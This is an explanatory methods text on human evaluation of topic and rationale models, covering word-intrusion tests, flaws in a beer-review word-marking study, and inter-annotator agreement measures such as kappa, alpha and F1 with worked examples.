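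Lucky guesses also raise the detection rate. Suppose a share k of people see the intruder and the rest pick one of the six words at random. The expected detection rate is then k + (1 − k)/6, so a rate of 0.5 corresponds to only 40% of people seeing the intruder.

### Where the intruder comes from

Chang and colleagues' rule does not define cutoffs for "improbable" and "probable". A common choice of cutoffs comes from *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), which applies the test to word embeddings, where each dimension ranks the whole vocabulary. The intruder is a word that ranks in the bottom half of the dimension being shown and in the top 10 percent of another dimension. In one example, the words are naval, industrial, technological, marine and identity, and the intruder is "identity".

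The source of the intruder can change the score a lot. Chi, Ouyang and colleagues (2018), in *Topic representation*, tried three sources with the same topics. They used a program that imitates human choices instead of asking people, so the exact figures may not carry over. For ordinary lists of the most probable words, it found this share of the intruders:

| Source of the intruder | Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia |
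| --- | --- | --- |
| Any word in the vocabulary | about 0.80 | over 0.93 |
| Top six words of another topic | about 0.77 | under 0.70 |
| Ranks 91 to 100 of the same topic | 0.61 | – |

On Wikipedia, the same model looks excellent or mediocre depending on the rule for choosing intruders, so detection rates from papers with different rules are hard to compare. An easy source of intruders doesn't guarantee a high score. Chang and McKeown (2019), in *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, drew intruders at random from the vocabulary of their celebrity news and professor reviews, and annotators found only 53 and 49 percent of them, respectively.

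Intruders from the same subject area as the topic are especially hard to spot. Morstatter and Liu built some topics they expected to be very easy, using words that occur almost only in sports news or almost only in social science and humanities abstracts. Workers did worse on these than on LDA's topics, probably because the intruder was also a sports word or a social science word and so fitted in with the rest.

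### Which words to show

A test that uses only a topic's top five words doesn't check any words ranked lower. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, therefore sample five of the top ten words for each item. Ying and colleagues sample four words from the topic's top twenty and the intruder from another topic's top twenty, with more probable words more likely to be chosen. They also merge words with a common root, because two forms of the same word in one item would show that the two belong together. *Interactive Topic Modeling with Anchor Words* (2019) reports a test that shows ten words per item. This lowers the chance level to about one in ten, but people have more to read, and more of the model's own words might look wrong.

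Scores also depend on how the model's words are ranked. Lists of the most probable words tend to include common words that fit almost any topic. In *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content* (2012), people found the intruder in such lists from LDA only about half the time for models with few topics, and 40 percent of the time with 100 topics. Chi and colleagues reranked each topic's words to favour those that are improbable in other topics. On the newsgroup posts, this raised the detection rate from 0.77 to about 0.85 with intruders from other topics. The topic model was the same, so a poor word list can cause a low score.

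Rare words cause a different problem. Hoyle and colleagues asked people whether they knew most of the words in each item. People said yes more than 90 percent of the time for LDA and one newer model, but only about 70 percent of the time for a neural model called D-VAE. One D-VAE topic includes conning, turrets, amidships and aft, which make sense together to someone who knows about warships. When Hoyle and colleagues removed the answers of people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's detection rate rose substantially. Whether to remove these answers depends on who will use the model, since a naval historian would know words that most people don't.

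Familiar words can also form a topic that makes sense only to people who know the documents. Bedroom, bath, taxes, market and broker come from real estate listings in the New York Times, and condolences, mourns, board of directors and heartfelt come from its death notices. Only 23 percent of people found the intruder in each of these topics, close to the 17 percent expected from guessing. Telling people what kind of documents the words come from might help, and Ying and colleagues do this in a training module before the test.

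### Control items

Control items have an obvious answer, so they show whether people are paying attention. Ying and colleagues mixed one into every ten items, and rejected and replaced all 267 answers from two people who had each missed more than four controls. Morstatter and Liu planned to drop anyone who missed over a quarter of their easiest questions, but nobody missed that many.

Researchers should test control items before using them to exclude anyone. Morstatter and Liu's supposedly easy topics were harder than the real ones, and a strict rule based on such items would exclude careful people.

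Ying and colleagues found that the single-word test was often too hard even for trained workers. They recommend showing four sets of four words instead, three from one topic and one from another. The common theme is easier to find with twelve words from the topic. For the 100-topic model, workers picked the right set nearly 85 percent of the time, against a chance level of 25 percent. When the researchers posted the same 500 items for each model a second time, the results were almost identical. A batch of 500 cost between 25 and 60 dollars, so cost is a weak reason to skip the test when ordinary workers can do it.

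### A test with expert vocabulary

Specialised text needs annotators who know the field. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, ran the test on topics from 16,917 articles in eight philosophy of science journals. They compared six kinds of topic model, each with roughly 10, 25 and 50 topics. Five philosophy students each answered 330 items, for a total of 1,650 answers.

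Each item showed a topic's top four words and one intruder, so a random guess had a one in five chance of being right. The intruder ranked in the bottom half of that topic's words and in the top 10 percent of another topic's. It also had to be about as frequent in the corpus as the four top words. Otherwise, people could spot it as the only common word among technical terms, or the only technical term among common words. The study also included control items with an obvious intruder.

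The students gave the same answer 80.3 percent of the time on average. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.688, above the 0.21 to 0.53 that Chang and McKeown report for their word clusters. This fairly high agreement makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for the differences between the models.

BERTopic had the highest detection rate, at 0.90, and Top2Vec the lowest, at 0.69. Both group documents by their embeddings, but BERTopic represents each group with words that are unusually frequent in it, while Top2Vec uses words whose embeddings lie close to the group's centre.

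An automatic coherence score, which measures how much the top words occur together in the corpus, put these two in the opposite order. The table lists the six kinds of model by how well people did:

| Model | Place in the intruder test | Automatic coherence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.90) | 0.52–0.62 |
| CFMF-emb | 2 | 0.67–0.70 |
| NMF | 3 | 0.59–0.67 |
| LDA | 4 | 0.47–0.55 |
| CFMF | 5 (0.80) | 0.69–0.72 |
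| Top2Vec | 6 (0.69) | 0.72–0.80 |

The two rankings have a correlation of −0.6, but six models are far too few to conclude that coherence is generally misleading. Nor is one ranking simply the reverse of the other, since LDA had the lowest coherence but came fourth in the intruder test. The coherence score also covers ten words per topic, but the students saw only four of them, so a list that starts badly and then improves would do better on coherence than in the test.

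The gap between BERTopic and Top2Vec is probably real. Each kind of model had about 55 items. Even if the five students always gave identical answers, so that each item counted only once, the 95 percent interval for the difference would be roughly 21 ± 15 points. By the same calculation, the 10-point gap between BERTopic and CFMF could be due to chance. Results for single models are even less certain. BERTopic's perfect score with 10 topics, for example, is based on only ten items.

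Prouteau and colleagues then checked whether some models had received easier intruders. They used embeddings to measure how similar each intruder was to the topic's four top words, and found that people did worse when the intruder resembled the topic. The correlation was only −0.145, so similarity explains about 2 percent of the variation between items. BERTopic and Top2Vec both seem to have had relatively easy intruders. Correcting for this lowered BERTopic's score by 1.35 points but left it in first place. Easy intruders can't explain why Top2Vec came last. I can only guess at the reason, but Top2Vec ignores how common words are when it chooses them, so some of its words may have been unfamiliar even to philosophy students.

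Top2Vec did best in a second test from the same study, called topic word mixing. Annotators saw eight words and decided whether they came from one topic or two similar topics. This measures how distinct the topics are from each other. The intruder test hardly measures that, because a model could produce the same coherent topic ten times and still get a high detection rate.

### Using words from rationales

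The same procedure works for the top words of an aspect, but some intruders are harder to spot. The first five palate words of the Multi-Target Masker are carbonation, medium, mouthfeel, body and smooth. If the intruder is a colour word such as "amber", most beer drinkers should find it. If it is "sweet", from the taste list, many will hesitate, since all six words could describe a sip of beer. Any intruder from another aspect is also a beer word, much like the sports words that confused Morstatter and Liu's workers.

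Words that describe two aspects need a separate check, because the masker study's ranking doesn't filter them out. It scores a word for each aspect by taking the word's share of the highlighted words and subtracting its average share over all aspects. Suppose "creamy" makes up 2 percent of the highlighted words for both palate and appearance, because reviewers use it for the body and the foam, and nothing for the other two aspects. Its average is 1 percent, so it scores 1 percent for both palate and appearance. It may rank high in both lists, but it would be a bad intruder for either because it fits both.

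A low detection rate for smell could mean the model mixes up smell and taste, or that reviewers use the same words for both. To find out which, researchers could build a second set of lists from the sentences the beer experts labelled and run the same test on them. If people struggle with those lists too, the problem lies in the language of beer reviews and not in the model.

There are also far fewer lists. A model with 50 topics gives 50 items, but a beer model with four aspects gives only four, so two annotators would provide eight answers in total. Sampling different words from each top ten produces more items, but they still test the same four lists. Annotators would also start to recognise the lists after a few items, so it would be a bad idea to show them the "correct" answer after each one, as Chang and colleagues did.

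A list of top words also leaves out their context. "Light" may come from "light body" or "light gold", and the list doesn't show which. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoid this problem by highlighting words within short passages to test the internal features of a language model. Each item has five passages, four that activate the feature and one intruder that doesn't. They highlight random words in the intruder, about as many as in the other passages, so that the amount of highlighting doesn't reveal it. People found the intruder 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance, but the only participants were the researchers themselves.

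For rationales, the items could be four passages the model highlights for palate and one it highlights for smell, each from a different review. This would test actual highlights instead of a summary of them, and there are thousands of reviews to draw from.

None of these versions checks whether the words match the name of the aspect. Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, illustrate this with two topics from a survey on immigration. Researchers had labelled one as prison followed by deportation and the other as deportation without prison, although the topics share five of their ten top words. People could find an intruder in both even if the labels were wrong. Topics are labelled after the model produces them, but a rationale's aspect is fixed from the start. If a model swapped its smell and appearance highlights, both lists would be as coherent as before and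 the detection rate wouldn't change.

Researchers could show the name along with the words. *Word Equations* (2020) runs the test both with and without such a hint, for example "ant" above the words beetle, insect, devote, bee and ants. With the hint, people can compare each word with the name instead of with the other words, so the result mixes how well the words cohere with how well they fit the name. Antognini and colleagues asked about fit directly in their word-marking test and also called the misfits "intruder words". But they planted no intruder, so their test has no correct answer and no chance level.

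## Asking annotators which top words do not fit an aspect

Antognini and colleagues ran their word-marking test on the Multi-Target Masker and three older kinds of model, and concluded that the masker generally finds better words. The test is quick, but its result depends on how the researchers build the word lists and how strict the annotators are.

### From highlights to a word list

A word's score for an aspect is its share of the words highlighted for that aspect, P(w|a), minus its average share over all aspects. The subtraction follows McAuley and colleagues. If the model highlights 50,000 words for palate and 1,000 of them are "carbonation", then P(carbonation|palate) = 0.020. The ten words with the highest scores make up the list. Attention models don't select words outright, so Antognini and colleagues used the models' attention values instead.

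Suppose "carbonation" has a share of 0.020 for palate and 0.002, 0.003 and 0.003 for the other three aspects. Its average is 0.028/4 = 0.007, so its palate score is 0.020 − 0.007 = 0.013. Here is what the same calculation does to other kinds of words, again with made-up numbers:

| Kind of word | Share for palate | Shares for the other aspects | Average | Palate score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
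| Mostly palate | 0.020 | 0.002, 0.003, 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Only palate | 0.020 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Palate and taste equally | 0.020 | 0.020, 0, 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Equally common everywhere | 0.050 | 0.050, 0.050, 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Common everywhere, slightly more so for palate | 0.060 | 0.050, 0.050, 0.050 | 0.0525 | 0.0075 |
| Rare, only palate | 0.002 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |

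The subtraction removes words that are equally common in every aspect, but it also lowers the scores of words that rightly belong to two aspects. A word with share p in m of the A aspects, and none in the rest, scores p × (1 − m/A) in each of those m aspects. With four aspects, a word that reviewers use equally for palate and taste scores a third less than an equally common word that they use only for palate. With three aspects, it scores half as much. Even if a model correctly highlights "creamy" for both the body and the foam, the word could drop out of both lists.

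The last two rows show another side effect. Because the score is a difference and not a ratio, a very common word that leans slightly towards palate scores higher than a rare word that reviewers use only for palate. This may be how words like "good" and "beer" get into some of the lists.

### What the two annotators did

Antognini and colleagues gave two annotators the top ten words for each aspect and asked them to identify the words that didn't match it. They did this for the full set of beer reviews, the decorrelated beer reviews, and a set of hotel reviews. They report that the masker's lists contained about 1.9 times fewer mismatched words than those of the other models, regardless of aspect or dataset.

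This can't be true of every dataset. The annotators found no misfits in the masker's hotel lists, so there is no ratio to calculate. On the decorrelated beer reviews, the other models averaged 3.3 misfits and the masker had one. The figure of 1.9 must come from pooling or averaging that the paper doesn't explain.

The paper also leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the test:

- It gives no figure for the agreement between the annotators.
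- It doesn't mention whether the annotators knew which model had produced a list, or whether the lists came in random order.
- It doesn't say who the annotators were or what they knew about beer.
- It marks "all words identified as unrelated to the aspect by the two annotators", which could mean the words that both of them marked or the words that either of them marked.

The last point can change the count considerably. If one annotator marks four words and the other marks three, with two in common, the list has two misfits if both annotators must mark a word and five if either one is enough. Antognini reprints the lists and the description in the 2022 thesis without answering any of these questions.

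Some misfits are obvious without annotators. On the full beer dataset, the masker's top words for appearance are head, lacing, smell, white, lace, retention, glass, aroma, tan and thin. "Smell" and "aroma" don't describe how a beer looks. Its list for smell starts with "taste". One possible reason is that reviewers often describe the smell right after the appearance. The masker's training favours long unbroken highlights, so a highlight could easily run a word or two into the next sentence.

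### Testing the claim

The decorrelated beer reviews allow the clearest check because Antognini and colleagues give exact counts for them. There are three aspects, since this dataset leaves out taste, so each model has 30 words:

| Model | Misfits among 30 words |
| --- | --- |
| Multi-Target Masker | 1 |
| Single-aspect model of Lei and colleagues | 2 |
| Sparse attention, all aspects in one model | 2 |
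| Attention, all aspects in one model | 6 |

The biggest difference is between the masker, with 1 misfit among its 30 words, and the attention model, with 6 among its 30. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two models were equally good. If the seven misfits were distributed at random among the 60 words, the masker would have at most one of them about 5 percent of the time. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

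Even this comparison favors the masker, because it uses only the worst of the three other models. Pooling all three gives 1 misfit in 30 against 10 in 90, and the p-value rises to about 0.29. One misfit against two is no evidence of a difference.

Fisher's test also treats each word as independent evidence, which isn't realistic. All ten words in a list come from the same model, apparently after a single training run. If that model tends to highlight the wrong sentence, several words from it can enter the list. The same two people also judged all the lists, so one annotator's habits affect many words.

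The models' word lists overlap heavily. Of the masker's 30 words, all but "caramel" for smell and "good" for palate also appear in at least one other model's list for the same aspect. The masker and the attention model share seven of their ten palate words, including "drinkability", which the annotators marked as not fitting for both models. The palate comparison between these two models therefore depends on three words each: "good", "mouth" and "thin" for the masker, and "overall", "finish" and "watery" for the attention model.

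The masker's first place on this dataset depends on one debatable word, "good". The annotators accepted it in the masker's palate list but counted "great" as a misfit in the attention model's appearance list, and it's hard to see why one would fit its aspect and the other wouldn't. If they had rejected "good" as well, the masker would have had two misfits, the same as two of the other models, and the p-value against the attention model would have been about 0.25.

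The masker may still be better than the attention model, since it had much higher precision on the sentence labels, measured on 994 reviews. The word-marking test adds very little evidence for this.

### No planted word, no right answer

For comparison, Stanik, Pietz and Maalej (2021), in *Unsupervised Topic Discovery in User Comments*, ran a hidden-intruder test with whole tweets instead of words, also using only two annotators. A program first sorted tweets to a telecommunications company into 425 topics. Each test item showed two tweets from one topic and one from another, in random order, and the annotators independently picked the one they thought didn't belong. Both picked the planted tweet in 95 percent of the 200 items.

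If both annotators had guessed, they would both have been right only one time in nine. The 95 percent result is therefore far better than chance, even with only two annotators. It doesn't show that the program can sort every tweet, because the program assigned no topic to 77 percent of them, and these were probably the harder ones.

A count of marked words can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows how many of the ten words don't fit. We therefore can't tell whether an annotator missed a misfit or marked a good word by mistake. Careless annotators also have no predictable average score, and one who marks nothing gives every model a perfect result.

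An annotator's strictness matters much less when they have to pick exactly one item. In a word-marking test, they can mark as many words as they like, and two careful annotators may have very different standards. A strict one might reject "light" for palate because it could also describe a colour, while a lenient one accepts anything a reviewer might write about the feel of a beer. If both apply their standards consistently, the models may keep the same ranking, but ratios such as "1.9 times fewer" can change. For example, if one model has one clear misfit and another has four, and each list also has three debatable words, a lenient annotator counts 1 against 4 (a ratio of 4) and a strict one counts 4 against 7 (a ratio of 1.75).

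Showing the name of the aspect also makes annotators more willing to see a connection between a word and that aspect. Under the heading "palate", most people will read "light" as "light body", even if the model took it from "light gold". The masker's hotel list for service includes "told" and "asked", and the annotators accepted both, perhaps because they thought of guests who asked reception for something. Few people would connect these words with service without the heading. Annotators still need the heading to catch swapped aspects.

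A deeper problem with using this test for rationales is that the annotators judged whether a word is about the aspect, while a rationale is supposed to give the reason for a rating. On the full beer dataset, they marked "bad" and "perfect" as misfits in the single-aspect model's palate list. Neither word is specific to the feel of a beer, but in "the mouthfeel is bad", the word "bad" explains the low rating much better than "mouthfeel" does. The test therefore favours models that highlight neutral nouns like "carbonation" over models that highlight opinions.

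Words that name the aspect have the same advantage. On the decorrelated reviews, the masker's list for smell includes "smell", "smells", "aroma", "aromas" and "nose". Half of the list therefore fits the aspect automatically, and a model that only highlighted the headings in reviews would score very well on this test.

### Guessing the aspect and the sentiment

People can also look at a highlighted passage, rather than a word list, and try to work out what it explains. Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, used this kind of test for a newer model, ConRAT. ConRAT picks several excerpts from a review, each with the same number of consecutive words, and combines them to predict the overall rating. It is trained without ratings for the separate aspects. They had ConRAT extract ten kinds of excerpt, kept the five that overlapped least, and matched each by hand to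 the closest of five aspects: appearance, smell, palate, taste and overall impression.

They compared ConRAT with four older rationale models, which they trained separately on the ratings for each aspect. An evaluator saw one excerpt, with the rest of the review hidden, and chose one of ten options, such as "Taste – Positive" or "Palate/Mouthfeel – Negative". An answer counted as correct only if both the aspect and the sentiment were right, so a random guess had a 10 percent chance of success. One excerpt that Antognini prints describes malt and hops that "played well together" and a long bitter finish, for which most people would probably choose positive taste.

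The evaluators were Mechanical Turk workers who had to be native English speakers from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia, with more than 1,000 earlier tasks and an approval rate of 98 percent. None of these requirements concerns beer, which is a weakness because earlier workers on the same platform had labelled beer sentences very badly. The paper doesn't report how many people judged each excerpt.

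Antognini and Faltings sampled 100 reviews, balanced between positive and negative, for every combination of model, aspect and excerpt length. Five models, five aspects and two lengths (10 and 20 words) gave 5,000 excerpts, and a third length of five words brought the total to 7,500. ConRAT had the highest success rate, followed by InvRAT, a model designed to ignore misleading correlations. The success rates appear only in charts.

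With 500 excerpts per model at each length, the sample is large enough to detect moderate differences. If success rates are near 50 percent and the excerpts are independent trials, a gap of about 6 percentage points between two models is statistically significant. For a single aspect, with 100 excerpts per model, the gap must be about 14 points.

The 10 percent baseline for the joint success rate applies only to someone who learns nothing from the excerpt. A person who recognises the sentiment but guesses the aspect succeeds 20 percent of the time. One who recognises the aspect but guesses the sentiment succeeds 50 percent of the time, so a success rate of 50 percent could come from excerpts that contain no opinion. Antognini and Faltings also plot the accuracy for aspect and sentiment separately, and other researchers should do the same.

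All the models caused the most errors on smell and palate. Antognini and Faltings suggest that people confuse these aspects with taste. That may be part of it, but many of the excerpts also came from the wrong part of the review. This is ConRAT's precision against the beer experts' sentence labels, for excerpts of ten words:

| Aspect | Precision |
| --- | --- |
| Overall impression | 88.0% |
| Appearance | 51.7% |
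| Taste | 45.3% |
| Smell | 32.6% |
| Palate | 23.0% |

About two thirds of the words in the smell excerpts lie outside the sentences about smell. If such an excerpt describes the taste and the evaluator answers "taste", the evaluator has read it correctly and the model has made the mistake. The other models have the same problem, as none gets above 34 percent for smell or 26 percent for palate at this length. These figures are far below the masker's, probably in part because the models had far fewer training reviews and each excerpt had to be one unbroken piece of fixed length. As with the word lists, adding excerpts from sentences that the beer experts labelled would help separate the two explanations.

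The test can be too easy because many reviewers organise their text with labels such as "taste:" or just "t:". In one review printed in the paper, the excerpt that RNP, one of the older models, selected for appearance includes the reviewer's label "a :". An evaluator who notices the label doesn't need to understand the rest. Hiding such labels would be a simple fix.

Even so, the guessing test is clearly better than word-marking. Each item has a right answer and a known chance level, annotators see words in context, and excerpts that contain an opinion score higher. Because the test uses actual highlights, researchers can also sample hundreds of items instead of judging the same three or four lists.

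### A repaired word-marking test

Word lists are still useful for a quick overview of what a model highlights. Most of the problems with the masker's test are cheap to fix:

1. **Write the rules first.** Decide whether general opinions ("good", "bad") and names of the aspect ("smell", "aroma") count as fitting. Give the annotators examples that don't appear in the lists.
2. **Mix the models' words.** At a minimum, shuffle the lists from different models and hide where they came from. It is better to pool all the models' words for an aspect, remove duplicates, and have people judge each word once. A word then gets the same verdict for every model.
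3. **Plant known misfits and known fits.** For smell, "amber" would be a good misfit and "fragrance" a good fit. Avoid words like "sweet", which could belong to several aspects. The planted words should be about as common as the others, or people may recognise them.
4. **Fix the combining rule.** Decide before anyone sees the answers whether a misfit needs a mark from one annotator or from both, and publish the separate marks as well.

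Pooling the four models' lists for the decorrelated beer reviews reduces 120 entries to 57 different pairs of word and aspect, 19 for each aspect. Adding five known misfits and five known fits per aspect brings the total to 87 judgements per annotator, which should take well under an hour.

The planted words make it possible to correct for strictness. Let h be the share of planted misfits that an annotator marks, f the share of planted fits that the annotator wrongly marks, and m the share of the model's words that the annotator marks. If t is the true share of misfits among the model's words, then we expect

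m = h × t + f × (1 − t), which gives t = (m − f)/(h − f).

Suppose an annotator marks 90 percent of the planted misfits, 10 percent of the planted fits and 20 percent of a model's words. The estimated share of real misfits among the model's words is then (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.125, or about one in eight. A stricter annotator marks 95 percent of the planted misfits, 30 percent of the planted fits and 38 percent of the same model's words. That is nearly twice as many of the model's words, but the estimate is almost the same, (0.38 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 0.123.

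This correction is rough. With 15 planted misfits, one missed word changes h by almost 7 percentage points. Planted words are also easier to judge than words like "drinkability", so the correction works poorly for debatable cases. If h is close to f, the annotator can't tell fits from misfits and the formula is useless, so it helps to compare the two before publishing the results.

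## Measuring agreement between two annotators

Antognini and colleagues give no agreement figure for their word-marking test, so a reader can't tell whether the two annotators saw the same misfits. To show how to calculate one, here is an invented result for a test of the same size as theirs on the full beer dataset. There are 40 words, ten for each of four aspects. The first annotator marks five words as misfits and the second marks six:

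| | Second annotator marks it | Second annotator doesn't | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator marks it | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| First annotator doesn't | 3 | 32 | 35 |
| Total | 6 | 34 | 40 |

### Four measures of agreement

**Raw agreement** is the share of items that get the same label from both annotators. Here it is (3 + 32)/40 = 87.5 percent, but 32 of the 35 agreements are on words that neither annotator marked. Two people who mark very little will always have high raw agreement, even if they never mark the same word.

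**Cohen's kappa** corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement, and Pe is the agreement we would expect if each annotator placed the same number of marks at random. The first annotator marks 12.5 percent of the words and the second marks 15 percent. The probability that both mark a word by chance is 0.125 × 0.15 = 0.019, and the probability that neither does is 0.875 × 0.85 = 0.744, so Pe is about 0.763. Po exceeds Pe by 0.112 out of a possible 0.237, which gives a kappa of 0.47.

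**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do/De

Do is the share of items on which the annotators disagree, 5/40 = 0.125. De is the disagreement expected by chance. To calculate it, we pool all 80 judgements, of which 11 are marks and 69 are not. Two judgements picked at random from this pool differ with probability 2 × 11 × 69/(80 × 79) = 0.240, so alpha is 0.48. For two annotators who label every item, alpha is only approximately equal to kappa, because kappa uses each annotator's own marking rate, while alpha pools them and makes a small correction for sample size. James (2026) describes them as equal in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures.

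Alpha works with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with rating scales where a small difference should count as less disagreement than a large one. Handling missing labels doesn't help with two annotators, because an item that only one of them labelled has no second label to compare.

**F1 on marked words** treats one annotator's marks as the model's highlight and the other's as the reference. Swapping the two doesn't change the score, which here is 2 × 3/(5 + 6) = 0.55. Medical researchers use the same quantity under other names, such as positive agreement. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* explains it most intuitively, as the share of all marks that the other annotator confirmed, here 6 out of 11.

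### Which measure suits which task

For highlighting, F1 on marked words is the best choice because it ignores text that neither annotator marked. Suppose two annotators highlight five and six words of a 145-word review, with three in common. Their F1 is 0.55, but their raw agreement is 97 percent just because the review is long. Kappa is 0.53 and approaches F1 as the unmarked text grows.

James also recommends F1 for passages, but describes a version that counts only exact matches. If one annotator highlights "thick body" and the other "medium thick body", this version scores the pair 0. Counting matching words instead gives 0.80, which seems much fairer for rationales.

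F1 does not correct for chance. In the 40-word example, random marking would give an F1 of about 0.14, so 0.55 is clearly better. But two annotators who each highlight half of every review at random would get about 0.50. It therefore helps to report how much each person marked.

F1 is also undefined for a text that nobody marked, and such texts can inflate other measures. Beaver, Freeman and Mueen (2017), in *An Annotated Corpus of Relational Strategies in Customer Service*, had four reviewers mark the parts of each customer request that weren't needed to understand it, and scored each pair of reviewers by the share of characters on which they made the same decision. They note that many unmarked requests raise a dataset's average, so they also calculated the score only for requests where reviewers agreed that there was something to mark. Fleiss' kappa for whether to mark anything at all was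 between 0.27 and 0.45.

Sentence labels usually have several categories, and few sentences have no label. Kappa or alpha works well here, along with a table showing which labels the annotators confuse. If a sentence can have several aspects, researchers can treat each aspect as a separate yes-or-no question.

Readers may want to check which formula a paper used. The 0.93 for the beer experts comes from a version that James lists under a different name, Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, which assumes that all labels are equally common. The difference is small here. If the most common label covered 30 percent of the sentences and the rarest 10 percent, for example, Cohen's version would still be about 0.93.

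For word marking, I would report F1 on marked words, kappa, and the table of four counts, so that readers can calculate the other measures from the table.

### Why rare labels lower kappa

In the table below, the five disagreements from the example stay fixed (two words marked only by the first annotator and three only by the second), while the number of the other 35 words that both annotators mark varies. AC1 is a proposed replacement for kappa.

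| Both mark | Neither marks | Raw agreement | Kappa | F1 on marked words | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 18 | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 25 | 87.5% | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 32 | 87.5% | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 34 | 87.5% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 35 | 87.5% | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.86 |

Kappa falls from 0.75 to below zero as marks become rarer, even though raw agreement stays the same. When marks are rare, two people agree on most words by chance, so little agreement beyond chance is possible and each disagreement lowers kappa more. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this in 1990 as a paradox of kappa.

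Their second paradox is that kappa can be higher when the annotators differ in how many words they mark. If the second annotator had made all five of the marks that the two don't share, the totals would be three and eight instead of five and six. Kappa would rise slightly, from 0.47 to 0.49, although one annotator would be much stricter than the other. Alpha would stay at 0.48.

Statisticians still disagree about what to do. Xie (2013) finds kappa's popularity puzzling after decades of criticism. Some proposed replacements change the estimate of chance agreement. The simplest, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, only rescales raw agreement to 2Po − 1, or 0.75 in the example. Gwet (2008) introduced AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. For two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of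 items the annotators mark. This estimate shrinks as marks get rarer, so AC1 stays high.

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared several measures and recommended the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala had invented. B is 0.85 for the 40 words. They consider it an advantage that B and AC1 stay close to raw agreement when two observers agree on only one of the two labels. That might make sense for some medical tests, but it is a serious flaw for word marking. In the last row of the table, AC1 is at its highest even though the annotators have no misfits in common.

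I think the drop in kappa mostly reflects a real problem. Suppose two annotators each judge 90 percent of words correctly and make their errors independently. Here is what happens with 1,000 words:

| | 500 real misfits | 100 real misfits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words each annotator marks | 500 | 180 |
| Of these, real misfits | 450 | 90 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| F1 on marked words | 0.82 | 0.50 |

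The annotators are equally accurate in both columns, so the lower kappa doesn't mean they were less careful. When misfits are rare, half of each person's marks are wrong, because each person marks 90 of the 900 good words (10 percent) and 90 of the 100 misfits (90 percent). This matters to anyone who wants to use the marks, and raw agreement doesn't show it.

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement separately for each label. In the 40-word example, agreement is 0.55 for marked words and 0.93 for unmarked ones. Reporting both figures avoids the argument over chance agreement and shows where the annotators disagree.

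### Intervals and verbal scales

A rough 95 percent interval for kappa is

kappa ± 1.96 × √(Po(1 − Po)/N)/(1 − Pe)

where N is the number of items. For the 40 words this is 0.47 ± 0.43, or from 0.04 to 0.91. The F1 is just as uncertain, since it depends on only eight words that anyone marked. If we treat these eight as independent trials, the interval for F1 is about 0.16 to 0.86. For highlights, it is again better to resample whole reviews.

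Many papers describe kappa in words instead of giving an interval. The usual scale comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). It labels a kappa below zero "poor" and divides the range from 0 to 1 into five steps of 0.2: slight, fair, moderate, substantial and almost perfect. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* compares this scale with Altman's 1991 version, which has the same cut-offs but some different labels. For example, kappas of 0.15 and 0.7 are "slight" and "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but "poor" and "good" on Altman's.

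The interval for the 40 words spans five of the six categories, from "slight" to "almost perfect". Landis and Koch give no derivation for their cut-offs, which they call "clearly arbitrary" and offer as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. The scale doesn't work very well even in that example, because kappa for the 149 patients from Winnipeg is 0.208, which falls in the gap between "slight" (up to 0.20) and "fair" (from 0.21).

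The scale also doesn't account for how common the labels are. In the 1,000-word example, the annotators' agreement would be "substantial" if there were 500 misfits but "fair" if there were 100, even though their accuracy was the same. Beaver and colleagues defend their own low kappas on similar grounds, citing earlier work suggesting that, with unequal categories, values from 0.2 to 0.45 may correspond to reviewers who are 80 to 90 percent reliable.

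Another popular rule is that kappa should be at least 0.8. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace it to a remark by Krippendorff about content analysis, where researchers correlate two hand-labelled variables. He observed that these correlations tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. This observation has little to do with scoring a model's highlights.

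### A study from September 2026

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two annotators judge explanations of features inside language models. A feature is an internal signal that responds to certain kinds of text. One feature responds to text about tourism and makes the model more likely to write names such as Malibu and Kauai. A program explains how the text that activates a feature relates to the words the feature makes more likely, and another language model scores the explanation. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether people would agree with these scores.

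Two researchers with experience in this field rated the explanations for 40 features on a scale of 1 to 5. They worked independently, without seeing the program's scores or each other's ratings. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as a pass. Their pass-or-fail decisions matched for 37 of the 40 features (92.5 percent), with a kappa of 0.826.

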